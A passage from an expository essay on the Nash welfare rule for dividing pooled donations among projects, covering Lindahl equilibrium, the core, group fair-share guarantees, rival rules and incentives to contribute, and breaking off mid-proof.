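At a person's prices, the cost of a distribution is proportional to the utility they would get from it. The Nash distribution costs them exactly $C_i$, and any distribution they like better costs more, so the Nash distribution is a Lindahl equilibrium. A person's price for a project, multiplied by the money the project receives, is the amount they pay toward it when the pool is split into personal parts. The price is therefore the fraction of the project's money that comes from them.

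The reverse also holds, as Kroer and Peters prove. With linear utility, a person spends only on projects that offer the most value per unit of price. So their prices for funded projects must be proportional to their values, and their contribution fixes the scale, which gives the formula above. Their price for an unfunded project must be at least what the formula gives, or they would want to buy some. The prices for each project add up to at most 1, so no score is above 1 and funded projects score exactly 1, which is the condition for the largest product.

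Kroer and Peters credit this equivalence to *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem* (Fain, Goel and Munagala, 2016), which brought Lindahl equilibrium into the study of city budgets. The equivalence also gives a simple proof that a Lindahl equilibrium exists, because the product always has a maximum, even when people value some projects at zero. Foley's proof relies on a fixed-point theorem and requires everyone to value every project at least a little.

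In the two-project example, the Nash distribution is $1.5a + 0.5b$, with utilities of 1.5 and 3. The prices are:

| | Price of $a$ | Price of $b$ | Cost of $1.5a + 0.5b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Person 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each person spends exactly their contribution of 1. Person 1 can afford at most 1.5 units of $a$ and has no use for $b$, even at a price of zero. Person 2 could buy 3 units of $a$ or 1 unit of $b$ instead, but either would give them the same utility of 3 they already have.

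Person 2 is indifferent among all the ways of spending their whole budget, so these prices would not lead them to this particular distribution, which someone has to calculate first. The prices also depend on total utility as well as on values. Both people value $a$ at 1, but person 1 pays twice as much for it because their total utility is half as large.

### Why people would not stay there by themselves

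A Lindahl equilibrium is generally not a Nash equilibrium of independent giving, because people who give directly do not face the personal prices. Suppose both people make the payments that the Nash welfare rule assigns them, so person 2 gives 0.5 to each project. If person 2 moves 0.5 from $a$ to $b$, project $a$ loses only 0.5, and person 2's utility rises from 3 to 4. At a personal price of 1/3, person 2 would have to give up 1.5 units of funding for $a$ to take back 0.5, and 1.5 is all the funding $a$ has.

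Fain and colleagues call the prices "purely hypothetical", and Brandl and colleagues describe the market as artificial. The prices are calculated from what people say they value, so they are only as accurate as those reports.

Quadratic funding comes closer to charging such prices. When money values are logarithmic, person 2 pays a third of a cent to give $a$ one more cent in the equilibrium that reaches the Nash distribution, and the sponsor pays the rest.

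In the compromise example, the prisoner's dilemma would disappear if people really faced their personal prices, because each person would pay only 1/2 per unit of the shared project $x$, which gets the whole pool. A unit of person 1's money would then buy two units of $x$, worth 2 to them. The formula gives their pet project $a$ a price of 0.75, so a unit of money spent on $a$ would also bring them 2. Because $a$ receives nothing, its price can be anything from 0.75 to 1, and at any price above 0.75 person 1 strictly prefers $x$.

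### The core

The core is a test of whether any group could do better with its own money. A group $S$ blocks a distribution $\delta$ if it can spend its members' contributions, and nothing more, in a way that gives every member at least as much utility as $\delta$ and at least one member strictly more. The core consists of the distributions that no group can block. (A weaker version counts a group as blocking only if all its members strictly gain.)

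Foley proved that Lindahl equilibria belong to the weaker version of the core. For the Nash distribution, personal prices give a short proof of membership in the stronger version. Suppose group $S$ could block $\delta$ by spending its money as $z$. At personal prices, $z$ costs each member $C_i u_i(z)/u_i(\delta)$, which is at least $C_i$ for every member and more than $C_i$ for at least one. Together, the members would therefore pay more than their total contributions. But everyone's prices for a project add up to at most 1, and prices are never negative, so the members' prices also add up to at most 1. Hence $z$ costs the group at most the amount of money in $z$, which is no more than the group's contributions. This is a contradiction, so no group can block the Nash distribution.

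The argument proves slightly more than the definition asks for:

$$\sum_{i \in S} C_i\, \frac{u_i(z)}{u_i(\delta)} \le \sum_{i \in S} C_i$$

However a group spends its own money, the contribution-weighted average of its members' ratios of new to old utility is at most 1. So the group cannot achieve an average percentage gain, weighted the same way, even if it makes some members worse off.

A group can also consist of one person. Each contributor's utility is therefore at least what they would get if the only funding were their own contribution, spent on their favourite project. In the two-project example, this guarantees person 1 a utility of 1 and person 2 a utility of 3, and they get 1.5 and 3 respectively.

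Other distributions are in the core too. If $t$ of the two units go to $a$, the utilities are $t$ and $6 - 2t$. Person 1 can block any distribution that gives them utility below 1, and person 2 can block any that gives them less than 3. Together they can't block anything, because every distribution in this example is efficient. So the core contains every distribution with $t$ between 1 and 1.5. At $t = 1$ it is $a + b$, the result of independent giving. At $t = 1.5$ it is the Nash distribution, which is the worst one in the core for person 2.

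A larger population does not narrow the range. With 1,000 copies of each person, the core still runs from spending half of the pool on $a$ to spending three quarters. In a market for private goods, by contrast, the core typically shrinks towards the competitive outcomes as the number of traders grows. Membership of the core is therefore a reason to accept the Nash welfare rule, but not to prefer it to every rival.

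### What a group assumes about everyone else

The definition is very pessimistic about what a group would get if it broke away, because it counts only what the group can buy with its own money and gives no value to anything others would fund.

If person 2 leaves the pool in the two-project example and spends their unit on $b$, their utility under the definition of the core is 3. But person 1 values only $a$ and would presumably keep funding it. Person 2 would still enjoy $a$ outside the pool, so their utility would actually be 4. A distribution can thus be in the core even though a donor loses by joining the pool.

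The obvious repair, letting a group count on everyone else's payments continuing unchanged, leaves the compromise example with no stable distribution. Someone acting alone would abandon any distribution except $a + b$, and the two people together would abandon $a + b$ for $x$.

A more moderate fix is to assume that the people who remain apply the Nash welfare rule to their own money. This allows putting everything on $x$, because if person 1 left, person 2 would fund $b$ and person 1 would get only 1.5. In the two-project example, though, it rules out $1.5a + 0.5b$ and leaves only $a + b$.

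The ordinary core protects people less the more they would benefit from projects that others would fund without them. Its pessimistic assumption, that people who leave get nothing from what others fund, would be realistic for a swimming club that shuts out former members. It fits charities badly, since a donor who cares about cancer research benefits from every grant to it. The core also gives no protection to people who contribute nothing, because a group without money can't fund an alternative.

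For a city budget, Fain and colleagues give each group of residents a claim to a share of the money in proportion to its size. No group can leave with its share, so the core tests whether each group has fair influence, and it matters less whether a threat to leave is believable. Contributors who own the money can withhold it in practice, and the core does not fully account for what happens then.

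### Lindahl equilibrium as a way of choosing

Lindahl equilibrium can also guide decisions that involve no real money. In *Pseudo Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2025) consider an organisation that has to choose among a few plans, such as different ways to allocate its offices, when members cannot pay one another. Each member gets a budget of tokens and uses them to buy chances of getting the plans at personal prices. The tokens have no other use. In equilibrium, everyone wants the same lottery over the plans, and the organisation carries it out.

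A member's share of the token money can be interpreted as their probability of winning when the organisation has a single prize that every member wants for themselves. Similarly, in the funding model, each project receives its supporter's contribution when nobody likes anyone else's project.

This model usually has several equilibria with different utilities, unlike the funding model. In one of Gul and Pesendorfer's examples, three members with equal budgets choose between two new office locations. Location $r$ gives them utilities of 1, 0 and 0.5, location $l$ gives them 0, 1 and 1, and not moving gives everyone 0. Any probability of moving to $l$ between about 57.7% and 66.7% is an equilibrium, with the remaining probability on $r$. The lowest of these probabilities maximises the product of utilities.

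The extra equilibria arise because nobody can buy chances that add up to more than 100%. The definition for the funding model has no such limit, so a person may demand more than the whole pool. If we add the limit to the two-project example, person 1 could pay the full price of $a$, while person 2 pays the full price of $b$ and gets $a$ free. Person 2 would otherwise demand an unlimited amount of $a$, but under the limit they are content with one unit of each project, so $a + b$ is an equilibrium too.

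Every split in the core of that example becomes an equilibrium. Gul and Pesendorfer prove a general result of this kind for two people, using a version of the core in which a group with a third of the token money can carry out its plan with probability one third and otherwise gets the fallback outcome. Lindahl equilibrium therefore singles out the Nash distribution only if people can consider purchases that the pool could never pay for. This weakens the case for treating the personal prices as uniquely fair.

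Gul and Pesendorfer also show that each person gets the same utility in every equilibrium if everyone regards each plan as either ideal or no better than the fallback, as with approval preferences.

### Limits on what a project can absorb

The equivalence no longer holds if projects have funding caps. Kroer and Peters give an example with three people who contribute 2 each. Persons 1 and 2 both value a project that can receive at most 3, and each also values a project that nobody else values. Person 3 values only a fourth project. All the positive values are 1.

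| | Shared project | Person 1's project | Person 2's project | Person 3's project | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash welfare rule, no cap | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4, 4, 2 |
| Nash welfare rule, cap of 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Lindahl equilibrium, cap of 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5, 3.5, 2 |

The cap on the shared project raises the funding of person 3's project from 2 to 3, although person 3 does not benefit from the shared project. The extra unit comes from persons 1 and 2, who get nothing from it. They could withdraw their 4 units, fund the shared project up to its cap and put 0.5 into each of their own projects, which would raise both utilities from 3 to 3.5. The Nash distribution is therefore outside the core, even in the weaker sense.

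The proof fails because the scores no longer equal 1. At the capped Nash distribution, the shared project has a score of 4/3 and person 3's project has a score of 2/3, so the formula's prices do not exactly cover each project's cost. The rule still comes within a factor of two of the core.

With caps, a Lindahl equilibrium is still in the core in its weaker sense. In 2016, Fain and colleagues asked whether an efficient algorithm could find such an equilibrium, and Kroer and Peters answered about a decade later. They rewrote the optimisation problem so that its unknowns are each person's payments to each project. Adding the caps to this version yields a Lindahl equilibrium, but adding them to the original does not.

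Caps also make it unclear who should pay for a popular project. Suppose two people contribute 1 each, both value a shared project that can take only 1, and each has another project of their own. If person 2 pays for the whole shared project, person 1 can spend their full contribution on their own project and gets a utility of 2, while person 2 gets 1. This is a Lindahl equilibrium, and so is the reverse. *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election*, a 2026 paper on electing committees, contains the same lopsided case. Kroer and Peters's method splits the cost of the shared project evenly, which leaves 0.5 for each person's own project. Funders face this problem in practice when a charity can use only a limited amount of additional money.

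A Lindahl equilibrium in which nobody pays for projects they consider worthless may also leave money unspent. If person 1's only acceptable project is fully funded, the rest of person 1's contribution is left over. This is wasteful in a city budget, but a donor could get the money back.

Different rules can select the same projects in real elections. Fain and colleagues computed distributions in the core for seven participatory budgeting elections and compared them with the distributions that maximised total utility. In Boston, more than 2,000 people voted on ten projects with a budget of $1 million. Both methods fully funded the same four projects. The core distribution gave a bike-lane project 74% of its cost and spread the rest over five others, while maximising total utility funded the bike lanes fully and a running track almost fully. After the researchers rounded the results so that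 each project received its full cost or nothing, both methods selected the same projects, as they did in almost all of the elections. One possible explanation they suggest is that these elections had no large minority of voters with distinct tastes, since the core would make the most difference when there is such a minority.

### Other utilities and harmful projects

Linear utility is sufficient for the equivalence but not necessary. Fain and colleagues show that it holds whenever doubling every project's funding doubles everyone's utility. It can fail when returns diminish at different rates. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, each of which values only its own project. Utility is the project's funding raised to the power 0.4 for the first group and 0.8 for the second. A Lindahl equilibrium divides the pool equally. The Nash welfare rule gives the first project a third and the second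 two thirds, so the first group would do better by leaving with its half of the pool. Both groups want as much money as possible for their project, so the unequal division comes entirely from the numbers used to represent their preferences.

The equivalence also changes when people have to share burdens. Cookson and colleagues study public bads, such as a landfill that must be built somewhere. Every option imposes costs, and the outcome is a lottery over the options. Proportional fairness and a suitably defined Lindahl equilibrium still coincide, but neither maximising nor minimising the product of costs gives a sensible rule. For instance, minimising the product can spare one person entirely at everyone else's expense.

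The core also needs a new definition for public bads. The usual definition assumes that a group gets nothing from everyone else, which is the worst case for public goods but the best case for public bads, because others would do it no harm. In one replacement that Cookson and colleagues propose, a group controls its share of the probability, and each member assumes that the rest falls on the option they like least.

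Under Lindahl equilibrium, larger groups can do worse than smaller ones. Suppose a landfill at site 1 would harm nine households, a landfill at site 2 would harm only a tenth, and each affected household would suffer equally. In the only equilibrium where every household faces some expected harm, the landfill goes to site 1 with probability 90%. If each household instead controlled a tenth of the probability, the landfill would go to site 1 with probability 10%. Cookson and colleagues find that Lindahl equilibrium works much better when, for each person, some option harms only that person, but landfill decisions rarely include such options.

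These results matter for a funding pool if some contributors consider a project harmful. The lowest value they can report is zero, which would mean they don't care how much the project receives. Allowing negative values would take the pool outside the model in which the Nash welfare rule has its guarantees.

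## Why the product: fair shares for groups and the rival rules

Many distributions can lie in the core, so the case for the Nash welfare rule needs a comparison with other ways of combining people's utilities. The two obvious rivals are maximising the sum of utilities and maximising the lowest utility.

### The sum and the minimum

In the two-project example, a unit spent on $a$ adds 2 to total utility and a unit spent on $b$ adds 3, so the sum rule puts everything on $b$ and leaves person 1 with nothing. Brandl and colleagues note that person 1 would then prefer not to take part.

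The minimum rule goes to the other extreme and gives the whole pool to $a$, because the lower of the two utilities, $t$ and $6 - 2t$, is largest at $t = 2$.

Both answers depend on the scale of people's values. Brandl and colleagues set each person's least valued acceptable project to 1, which gives person 2 the values $(1, 3)$. Setting each person's favourite project to 1 would be just as natural. Person 2's values would then be $(1/3, 1)$, and their preferences over distributions would stay the same. A unit on $a$ would add 4/3 to total utility and a unit on $b$ only 1, so the sum rule would move everything from $b$ to $a$. Person 2's utility would be $2 - 2t/3$, which equals person 1's at $t = 1.2$.

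| Values of person 2 | Sum rule | Minimum rule | Nash welfare rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 3)$ | $2b$ | $2a$ | $1.5a + 0.5b$ |
| $(1/3, 1)$ | $2a$ | $1.2a + 0.8b$ | $1.5a + 0.5b$ |

There is a good argument for the sum rule if everyone's benefit can be measured in a common unit, but ratings from 0 to 10 do not provide such a unit.

Approval preferences largely avoid this problem, because everyone's utility is then an amount of money. The rules still differ in how they treat groups. Suppose nine people approve only of $a$, one person approves only of $b$, and each contributes 1. The sum rule gives all 10 units to $a$, the minimum rule gives 5 to each project, and the Nash welfare rule gives 9 to $a$ and 1 to $b$.

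The minimum rule gives the same result whether $a$ has nine supporters or one, if the pool stays the same size. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) point out in *Fair mixing* that a voter who shares someone else's preferences has no reason to vote under this rule. They find the rule reasonable when a club has to offer every member some important training, but not when residents divide a budget.

Adjusting the minimum rule to account for contributions doesn't help. If the rule maximised the lowest ratio of utility to contribution, a single supporter of $a$ who contributed 9 would get 9 units for $a$, but nine supporters who contributed 1 each would still get only 5.

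With approval preferences, the sum rule is efficient and gives nobody a reason to misreport, as Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong (2005) show in *Collective choice under dichotomous preferences*. But it can spend a minority's money entirely on other people's projects.

### What a group is owed

*Fair mixing* sets out several minimum guarantees for people with approval preferences. In its model, each of $n$ people controls an equal share of the pool. When people contribute their own money, each person's contribution replaces that equal share.

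Individual fair share requires that at least $C_i$ reaches projects that person $i$ approves of. In the ten-person case, the sum rule fails this test because the supporter of $b$ contributes 1 and gets nothing, while the minimum rule passes.

Unanimous fair share extends the guarantee to groups whose members approve of exactly the same projects. Those projects must together receive at least the group's total contribution. The minimum rule fails this requirement because the nine supporters of $a$ are owed 9 and it gives them only 5.

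The Nash welfare rule meets both guarantees because it is decomposable. For the same reason, it meets a broader guarantee that Duddy (2015) proposed in *Fair sharing under dichotomous preferences*. This guarantee requires that, for every group, the projects that at least one member approves of together receive at least the group's total contribution.

These guarantees can hold even when people make poor use of an interest they share. *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes* (Aziz, Lederer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with six people, who here contribute 1 each. Persons 1, 2 and 3 all approve of $a$, and each also approves of one of the projects $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$. Persons 4, 5 and 6 approve only of $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ respectively.

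| | Money to $a$ | Money to each $b$ project | Utility of persons 1–3 | Utility of persons 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum rule | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Minimum rule | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Nash welfare rule | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

The minimum rule's distribution is decomposable, since two people can pay for each $b$ project. But persons 1, 2 and 3 together contribute 3. If they had spent it all on $a$, each would have a utility of 3 instead of 2.

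Average fair share rules this out. It requires that, in any group whose members all approve of at least one common project, the average utility, weighted by contributions, is at least the group's total contribution. In the six-person case, the three supporters of $a$ must average at least 3, and the Nash welfare rule gives them an average of exactly 3.

The condition on scores proves that the Nash welfare rule always meets this guarantee. With approval preferences, a project's score is the sum of $C_i/u_i(\delta)$ over its supporters, and at the Nash distribution no score exceeds 1. So for any group $S$ of people who all approve of the same project,

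$$\sum_{i \in S} \frac{C_i}{u_i(\delta)} \le 1$$

Let $C_S$ denote the group's total contribution. Dividing $C_S$ by the left-hand side gives the weighted harmonic mean of the members' utilities, which must therefore be at least $C_S$. An ordinary average is never below the harmonic mean, so it is also at least $C_S$. Because the harmonic mean is sensitive to low values, the rule guarantees a little more than average fair share requires.

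Average fair share can single out the Nash distribution where the core does not. In a case adapted from *Fair mixing*, five people contribute 1 each. Person 1 approves of $a$, $b$ and $c$, person 2 of $a$, person 3 of $b$ and $d$, person 4 of $c$ and $d$, and person 5 of $d$. Let the letters also stand for the amounts the projects receive. Persons 1 and 2 share an interest in $a$, so their utilities must add up to at least 4. Persons 3, 4 and 5 share an interest in $d$, so theirs must add up to at least 9:

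$$2a + b + c \ge 4, \qquad b + c + 3d \ge 9$$

Adding these and using $a + b + c + d = 5$ gives $d \ge 3$. That leaves at most 2 units for the other projects, and the first inequality holds only if $a$ receives 2 units. The only distribution that passes is $2a + 3d$, which the Nash welfare rule chooses. The core also contains $a + 0.75b + 0.75c + 2.5d$, which leaves persons 1 and 2 with an average utility of 1.75.

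Neither guarantee implies the other in general. But Aziz, Lederer and colleagues prove that with equal contributions, any distribution in the core gives these groups at least half of their average fair share. They know of no rule besides the Nash welfare rule that always satisfies both guarantees.

### Why the logarithm

The sum and Nash welfare rules belong to a large family. Each member of the family picks an increasing function $f$ and maximises

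$$\sum_i C_i\, f(u_i(\delta))$$

Taking $f(u) = u$ gives the sum, weighted by contributions, and $f(u) = \log u$ gives the Nash welfare rule. In a 2002 working paper, Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong proved that, for approval preferences, only the logarithm guarantees unanimous fair share. Greger states their result for functions that are continuous and strictly concave, meaning that each extra unit of utility adds less than the one before. Brandl and colleagues note that the result extends easily to linear utilities.

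Two groups with nothing in common are enough to see why, if $f$ has a derivative. One group contributes $z_1$ in total and approves only of $a$. The other contributes $z_2$ and approves only of $b$. If $a$ receives $t$, the rule maximises

$$z_1 f(t) + z_2 f(z_1 + z_2 - t)$$

Unanimous fair share requires at least $z_1$ for $a$ and at least $z_2$ for $b$. That uses up the pool, so the maximum has to be at exactly $t = z_1$. Setting the derivative to zero there gives

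$$z_1 f'(z_1) = z_2 f'(z_2)$$

This must hold for groups of every size, so $z f'(z)$ is a constant $k$. Hence $f'(z) = k/z$ and $f(z) = k \log z$ plus a constant. Since $f$ is increasing, $k$ is positive, and neither constant affects which distribution is best. (If the size of the pool is fixed, a third group is needed so that $z_1$ and $z_2$ can vary independently.)

Other functions favour one group or the other. The table returns to the case of nine supporters of $a$ and one of $b$:

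| What the rule maximises | Money to $a$ | Money to $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of $u$ | 10 | 0 |
| Sum of $\sqrt{u}$ | 9.88 | 0.12 |
| Sum of $\log u$ | 9 | 1 |
| Sum of $-1/u$ | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Lowest $u$ | 5 | 5 |

With square roots, the money divides in proportion to the squares of the groups' contributions, 81 to 1. With $-1/u$, it divides in proportion to their square roots, 3 to 1. Compared with the logarithm, functions that curve more strongly give small groups a larger share of the money, and functions that curve less give them a smaller share.

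The result depends on protecting groups as well as individuals. Suppose a rule maximises the sum of $\sqrt{C_i\, u_i}$. If one person contributes 9 and supports $a$, and another contributes 1 and supports $b$, then $a$ gets 9 units and $b$ gets 1. If nine people contribute 1 each to support $a$ instead, $a$ gets 9.88. The rule gives individuals who support different goods their fair shares, but it gives a group that supports the same good more than its share.

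The logarithm has another benefit when society divides into camps with no projects in common. If a camp's projects receive $z$ in total, each member's log utility is $\log z$ plus a term that depends only on how the camp divides its money. The division within one camp therefore doesn't affect how much another camp receives. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin call this decentralisation and show that the sum and minimum rules lack it. For example, if three people contribute 1 unit each and each approves of only one project, all different, both rules can give every project 1 unit. If persons 2 and 3 then agree on a single project, person 1's project drops to 0 under the sum rule, rises to 1.5 under the minimum rule and stays at 1 under the Nash welfare rule.

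All this assumes that a rule should maximise a sum of the same function of everyone's utility. Guerdjikova and Nehring's 2014 characterisation, which also concerns approval preferences, does not. They were studying how to weight information sources of differing reliability, and their "diversity value" is the set of all distributions that maximise the product. According to Aziz, Lederer and colleagues, it is the only rule choosing convex sets of distributions that satisfies efficiency, continuity, a mild form of proportionality, indifference to removing projects that receive nothing, and population consistency.

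Population consistency requires that if two separate groups of voters merge and some divisions of the money are best for both, the merged group chooses exactly those divisions. The Nash welfare rule satisfies this because the merged group's sum of logarithms is the two groups' sums added together. A division that maximises both sums also maximises their total, and any other division has a lower total because it falls short in at least one sum. The sum rule is population consistent for the same reason, so ruling it out depends largely on the proportionality condition.

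Aziz, Lederer and colleagues show that this kind of consistency has limits, because a project can have the largest share in each of two districts and still receive a smaller share in a joint vote than in either district.

### Sending each person's money to popular projects

With approval preferences, the most serious rival is the conditional utilitarian rule, which Duddy introduced in 2015. For each project, the rule adds up the contributions of everyone who approves of it. It then gives each person's money to whichever of their approved projects has the largest total, splitting the money equally if several tie. The rule is decomposable by construction, and among decomposable distributions it always picks one with the highest contribution-weighted sum of utilities.

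It is much simpler than the Nash welfare rule. A donor can check where their money went by comparing a few totals, and the amounts are never irrational numbers. Donors also have no reason to misreport which projects they approve of. Aziz, Lederer and colleagues say that even experts often find it hard to verify a Nash distribution by hand, and that under the Nash welfare rule a project can lose money when one more person approves of it, which would be hard to explain to a charity.

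In the six-person case, the conditional utilitarian rule spends the money of persons 1, 2 and 3 on $a$ because it has three supporters, while each $b$ project has only two. The other three people pay for their own $b$ projects. Each supporter of $a$ gets a utility of 4 and each of the others gets 1, for a total of 15, compared with 13.5 under the Nash welfare rule. But persons 4, 5 and 6 get no more than they paid for, although each of them shares a project with someone else.

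The rule's first loss is efficiency. In another case adapted from *Fair mixing*, five people contribute 1 each:

| | Approves of | Where their money goes |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | $b$ and $d$ | 1 to $d$ |
| Person 2 | $c$ and $d$ | 1 to $d$ |
| Person 3 | $a$ and $b$ | 0.5 to $a$, 0.5 to $b$ |
| Person 4 | $a$ and $c$ | 0.5 to $a$, 0.5 to $c$ |
| Person 5 | $d$ | 1 to $d$ |

Now suppose the 0.5 on $b$ and the 0.5 on $c$ go to $a$ and $d$ instead, adding 0.5 to each. Persons 1 to 4 are as well off as before, because each loses 0.5 on one approved project and gains 0.5 on another. Person 5 gains 0.5, so the original distribution was inefficient.

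The waste can be much larger in big groups. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin construct cases with $n$ equal contributors where another distribution would multiply everyone's utility by a factor that grows like the cube root of $n$. They also prove that with 100 people, no other distribution can give everyone more than about 1.9 times as much utility.

The second loss is average fair share. Suppose eight people contribute 1 each:

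- Persons 1, 2 and 3 all approve of $a$, and each also approves of one of $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$.
- Persons 4, 5 and 6 approve of all three $b$ projects and of $c$.
- Persons 7 and 8 approve only of $c$.

Project $a$ has three supporters, each $b$ project has four, and $c$ has five. Persons 1, 2 and 3 therefore send their money to three different $b$ projects, expecting the other supporters of those projects to contribute too, but those supporters all fund $c$. Each of the three gets a utility of 1. The Nash welfare rule chooses $3a + 5c$ and gives them 3 each. If each of the two groups of three had 100 people instead, the members of the first group would get 1 each instead of 100. Aziz, Lederer and colleagues prove that the shortfall can grow in proportion to the number of people.

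Their own proposal, the maximum payment rule, corrects this by working in rounds. In each round, the project with the most supporters who still have money receives all of those supporters' money. In the eight-person case, $c$ receives 5 units first. That leaves only persons 1, 2 and 3 with money, and $a$ is the most popular project among them, so the result is again $3a + 5c$. The rule always provides at least half of average fair share, and a project never loses money by gaining a supporter. But like the conditional utilitarian rule, it is not always efficient.

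The Nash welfare rule sacrifices some total utility for its guarantees. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin simulated random approvals with 3 to 20 people and 3 to 20 projects. The rule achieved on average 88% to 98% of the highest possible sum of utilities, depending on the numbers of people and projects, and the worst single result was about 70%. The conditional utilitarian rule did slightly better on this measure. Random approvals have no organised minorities or camps, so the simulations are weak evidence about the situations where the guarantees matter most.

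The simpler rules also cannot use differences in how strongly people feel. In the two-project example, both people find $a$ acceptable and only person 2 finds $b$ acceptable, so the conditional utilitarian rule would put everything on $a$, even if person 2 valued $b$ a hundred times as much as $a$.

### Fairness per euro or per person

Once contributions replace equal shares, all these guarantees protect groups in proportion to the money they contribute, so one large contributor can have the same claim as a whole group of small ones. The main objection to calling the Nash welfare rule fair is that these claims depend on contributions, which are a poor measure of need or sacrifice. Giving €5 may be a greater sacrifice for a poor donor than giving €500 is for a rich one.

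A large contributor can affect where other people's money goes. Suppose persons 1 and 2 contribute 1 each. Person 1 approves of $a$ and $x$, and person 2 approves only of $x$. The rule puts both units on $x$, and each person has a utility of 2. Person 3 then joins with a contribution of 10 and approves only of $a$. The rule gives about 10.91 to $a$ and 1.09 to $x$. Person 1 now gets nearly all of their utility from $a$ and contributes 0.91 to it. Person 2's utility falls from 2 to 1.09, barely more than the 1 they would get from their own contribution alone.

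One reply is that the exponents represent ownership, not whose welfare matters more. With equal exponents, person 3 would pay in 10 but get only 6 for $a$, and would have good reason to leave the pool. On this view, governments should deal with unequal wealth through taxes and transfers, which do that better than a rule for spending voluntary gifts can.

That reply works only when the contributors own the money. When a city or a sponsor provides the pool, the organiser can give everyone an equal notional contribution, as in *Fair mixing*. Every guarantee then holds per person, including people who could not afford to contribute. The *cinque per mille* could work this way, with each signature directing the average amount, about €33, whatever the signer's income.

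Mixed pools allow a compromise in which each person's exponent is their gift plus an equal share of the sponsor's money. These exponents still add up to the pool, so the proofs carry over, and everyone's claim is at least as large as their gift. In Gitcoin's October 2025 rounds, an equal share of the matching funds would have been roughly $233 per donor. Someone who gave $1,000 would have had about five times the weight of someone who gave $1, instead of a thousand times. But every fake account that gave $1 would also have gained a claim to $233, so the organiser would again need to check identities.

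## What a person gains by contributing more

The fairness guarantees take everyone's contribution as given. But people who own their money also decide how much of it to contribute, and they will hold some back if contributing another euro benefits them too little.

### The guarantee

Brandl and colleagues call a rule contribution incentive-compatible if each extra unit a person contributes raises their utility by at least what a unit spent on their least valued acceptable project would add. Let $m_i$ be that value, the smallest of person $i$'s values above zero. Let $C$ be a list of contributions, and let $C'$ be the same list except that person $i$ contributes a smaller amount $C_i'$. If the rule picks $f(C)$ and $f(C')$, the condition is

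$$u_i(f(C)) - u_i(f(C')) \ge (C_i - C_i')\, m_i$$

and it has to hold whatever the others contribute. The main theorem of Brandl and colleagues is that the Nash welfare rule satisfies it.

With approval preferences, $m_i$ is 1. If you contribute €30 more, at least €30 more reaches projects you approve of. The increase can exceed €30, because the rule may also move other people's money towards those projects.

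Whether this is enough reason to contribute depends on what else people could do with their money. If a unit that person $i$ keeps is worth no more to them than $m_i$, contributing their whole budget $B_i$ is a weakly dominant choice, which means that no smaller contribution would leave them better off, whatever the others do. For the *cinque per mille*, the condition is that a euro in the state's general budget is worth no more to the taxpayer than a euro for the organisation they value least among those they find acceptable.

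The argument also relies on every kept unit being equally valuable, an assumption that Greger points out and economists call quasi-linearity. For someone on a low income, the last €100 in the bank is probably worth far more than the first €100 they gave away, so the theorem gives them a reason to contribute only until a kept euro becomes worth more than $m_i$.

### Why most rules fail

Few efficient rules meet this condition, although it looks mild. In the earlier case, where nine people support $a$, one supports $b$ and each contributes 1, the supporter of $b$ gains nothing under the sum rule and only 0.12 under the rule that maximises the sum of square roots. Under the minimum rule, if a tenth supporter of $a$ joins and contributes 1, each project gets 5.5 instead of 5, so the newcomer gains only 0.5.

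The square-root rule does have a weaker property, strict participation. With approval preferences, this means that if a tenth of the others' money already goes to projects you approve of, more than a tenth of yours will too, and contributing doesn't make the others' money less useful to you. Brandl and colleagues note that many rules that maximise a sum of some function of utilities have this property, but that among them only the Nash welfare rule is contribution incentive-compatible.

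Spending each person's money only on acceptable projects is not enough either. A perverse rule could send each person's money to whichever of their approved projects has the fewest supporters, splitting ties evenly. Suppose person 1 approves of $a$ and $b$, person 2 approves only of $a$, and each has 1 unit to give. If person 1 contributes alone, each project gets 0.5. When person 2 joins, their unit goes to $a$, but $b$ now has fewer supporters, so person 1's whole unit goes to $b$. Project $a$ ends up with 1 instead of 0.5, so person 2 gains only 0.5 by contributing 1.

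The conditional utilitarian rule is contribution incentive-compatible with approval preferences, but it is not always efficient. Brandl and colleagues know of no rule except the Nash welfare rule that has both properties for any number of projects. They think it may be the only one, but nobody has proved this, and Greger lists it as an open problem.

### How the proof works

In the proof, we scale person $i$'s values so that $m_i = 1$ and write $U = u_i(\delta)/|C|$ for their utility per unit of money in the pool. We then track how $U$ changes as their contribution grows.

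The first step is to show that $U$ never falls. *Coordinating Charitable Donations* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2023) gives a short argument for this under Leontief utility, and the argument also works for linear utility. Suppose person $i$ adds $s$ to their contribution. When the old and new distributions are both scaled to a pool of one unit, the old one maximises $F$, the sum of log utilities weighted by the old contributions, and the new one maximises $F + s \log u_i$. If person $i$'s utility were lower at the new distribution, the old one would have a higher value of $F + s \log u_i$, because its $F$ is at least as high. This contradicts the fact that the new distribution maximises that sum.

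A person's utility grows at least in proportion to the pool. This is enough if their utility per unit of the pool is already 1 or more, because each new unit then adds at least 1. It is far too little for someone with unusual tastes in a large pool. If the pool is 100 and their utility is 10, proportional growth guarantees only 0.1 from the next unit.

When $U$ is below 1, Brandl and colleagues prove a stronger bound:

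$$\frac{dU}{dC_i} \ge \frac{1 - U}{|C|}$$

To see why this is the right target, recall that $u_i = |C|\, U$ and that the pool grows by one unit for each unit contributed. Utility therefore grows at the rate

$$U + |C|\, \frac{dU}{dC_i} \ge U + (1 - U) = 1$$

Integrating from the smaller contribution to the larger one gives the theorem.

The bound itself comes from testing one particular change in spending. Suppose person $i$ contributes a tiny extra amount $\varepsilon$. Starting from the old distribution, increase the funding of each of their acceptable projects by a small fraction $t$, and cut all other projects by whatever common fraction keeps the total fixed. This tilt affects the new objective in two ways:

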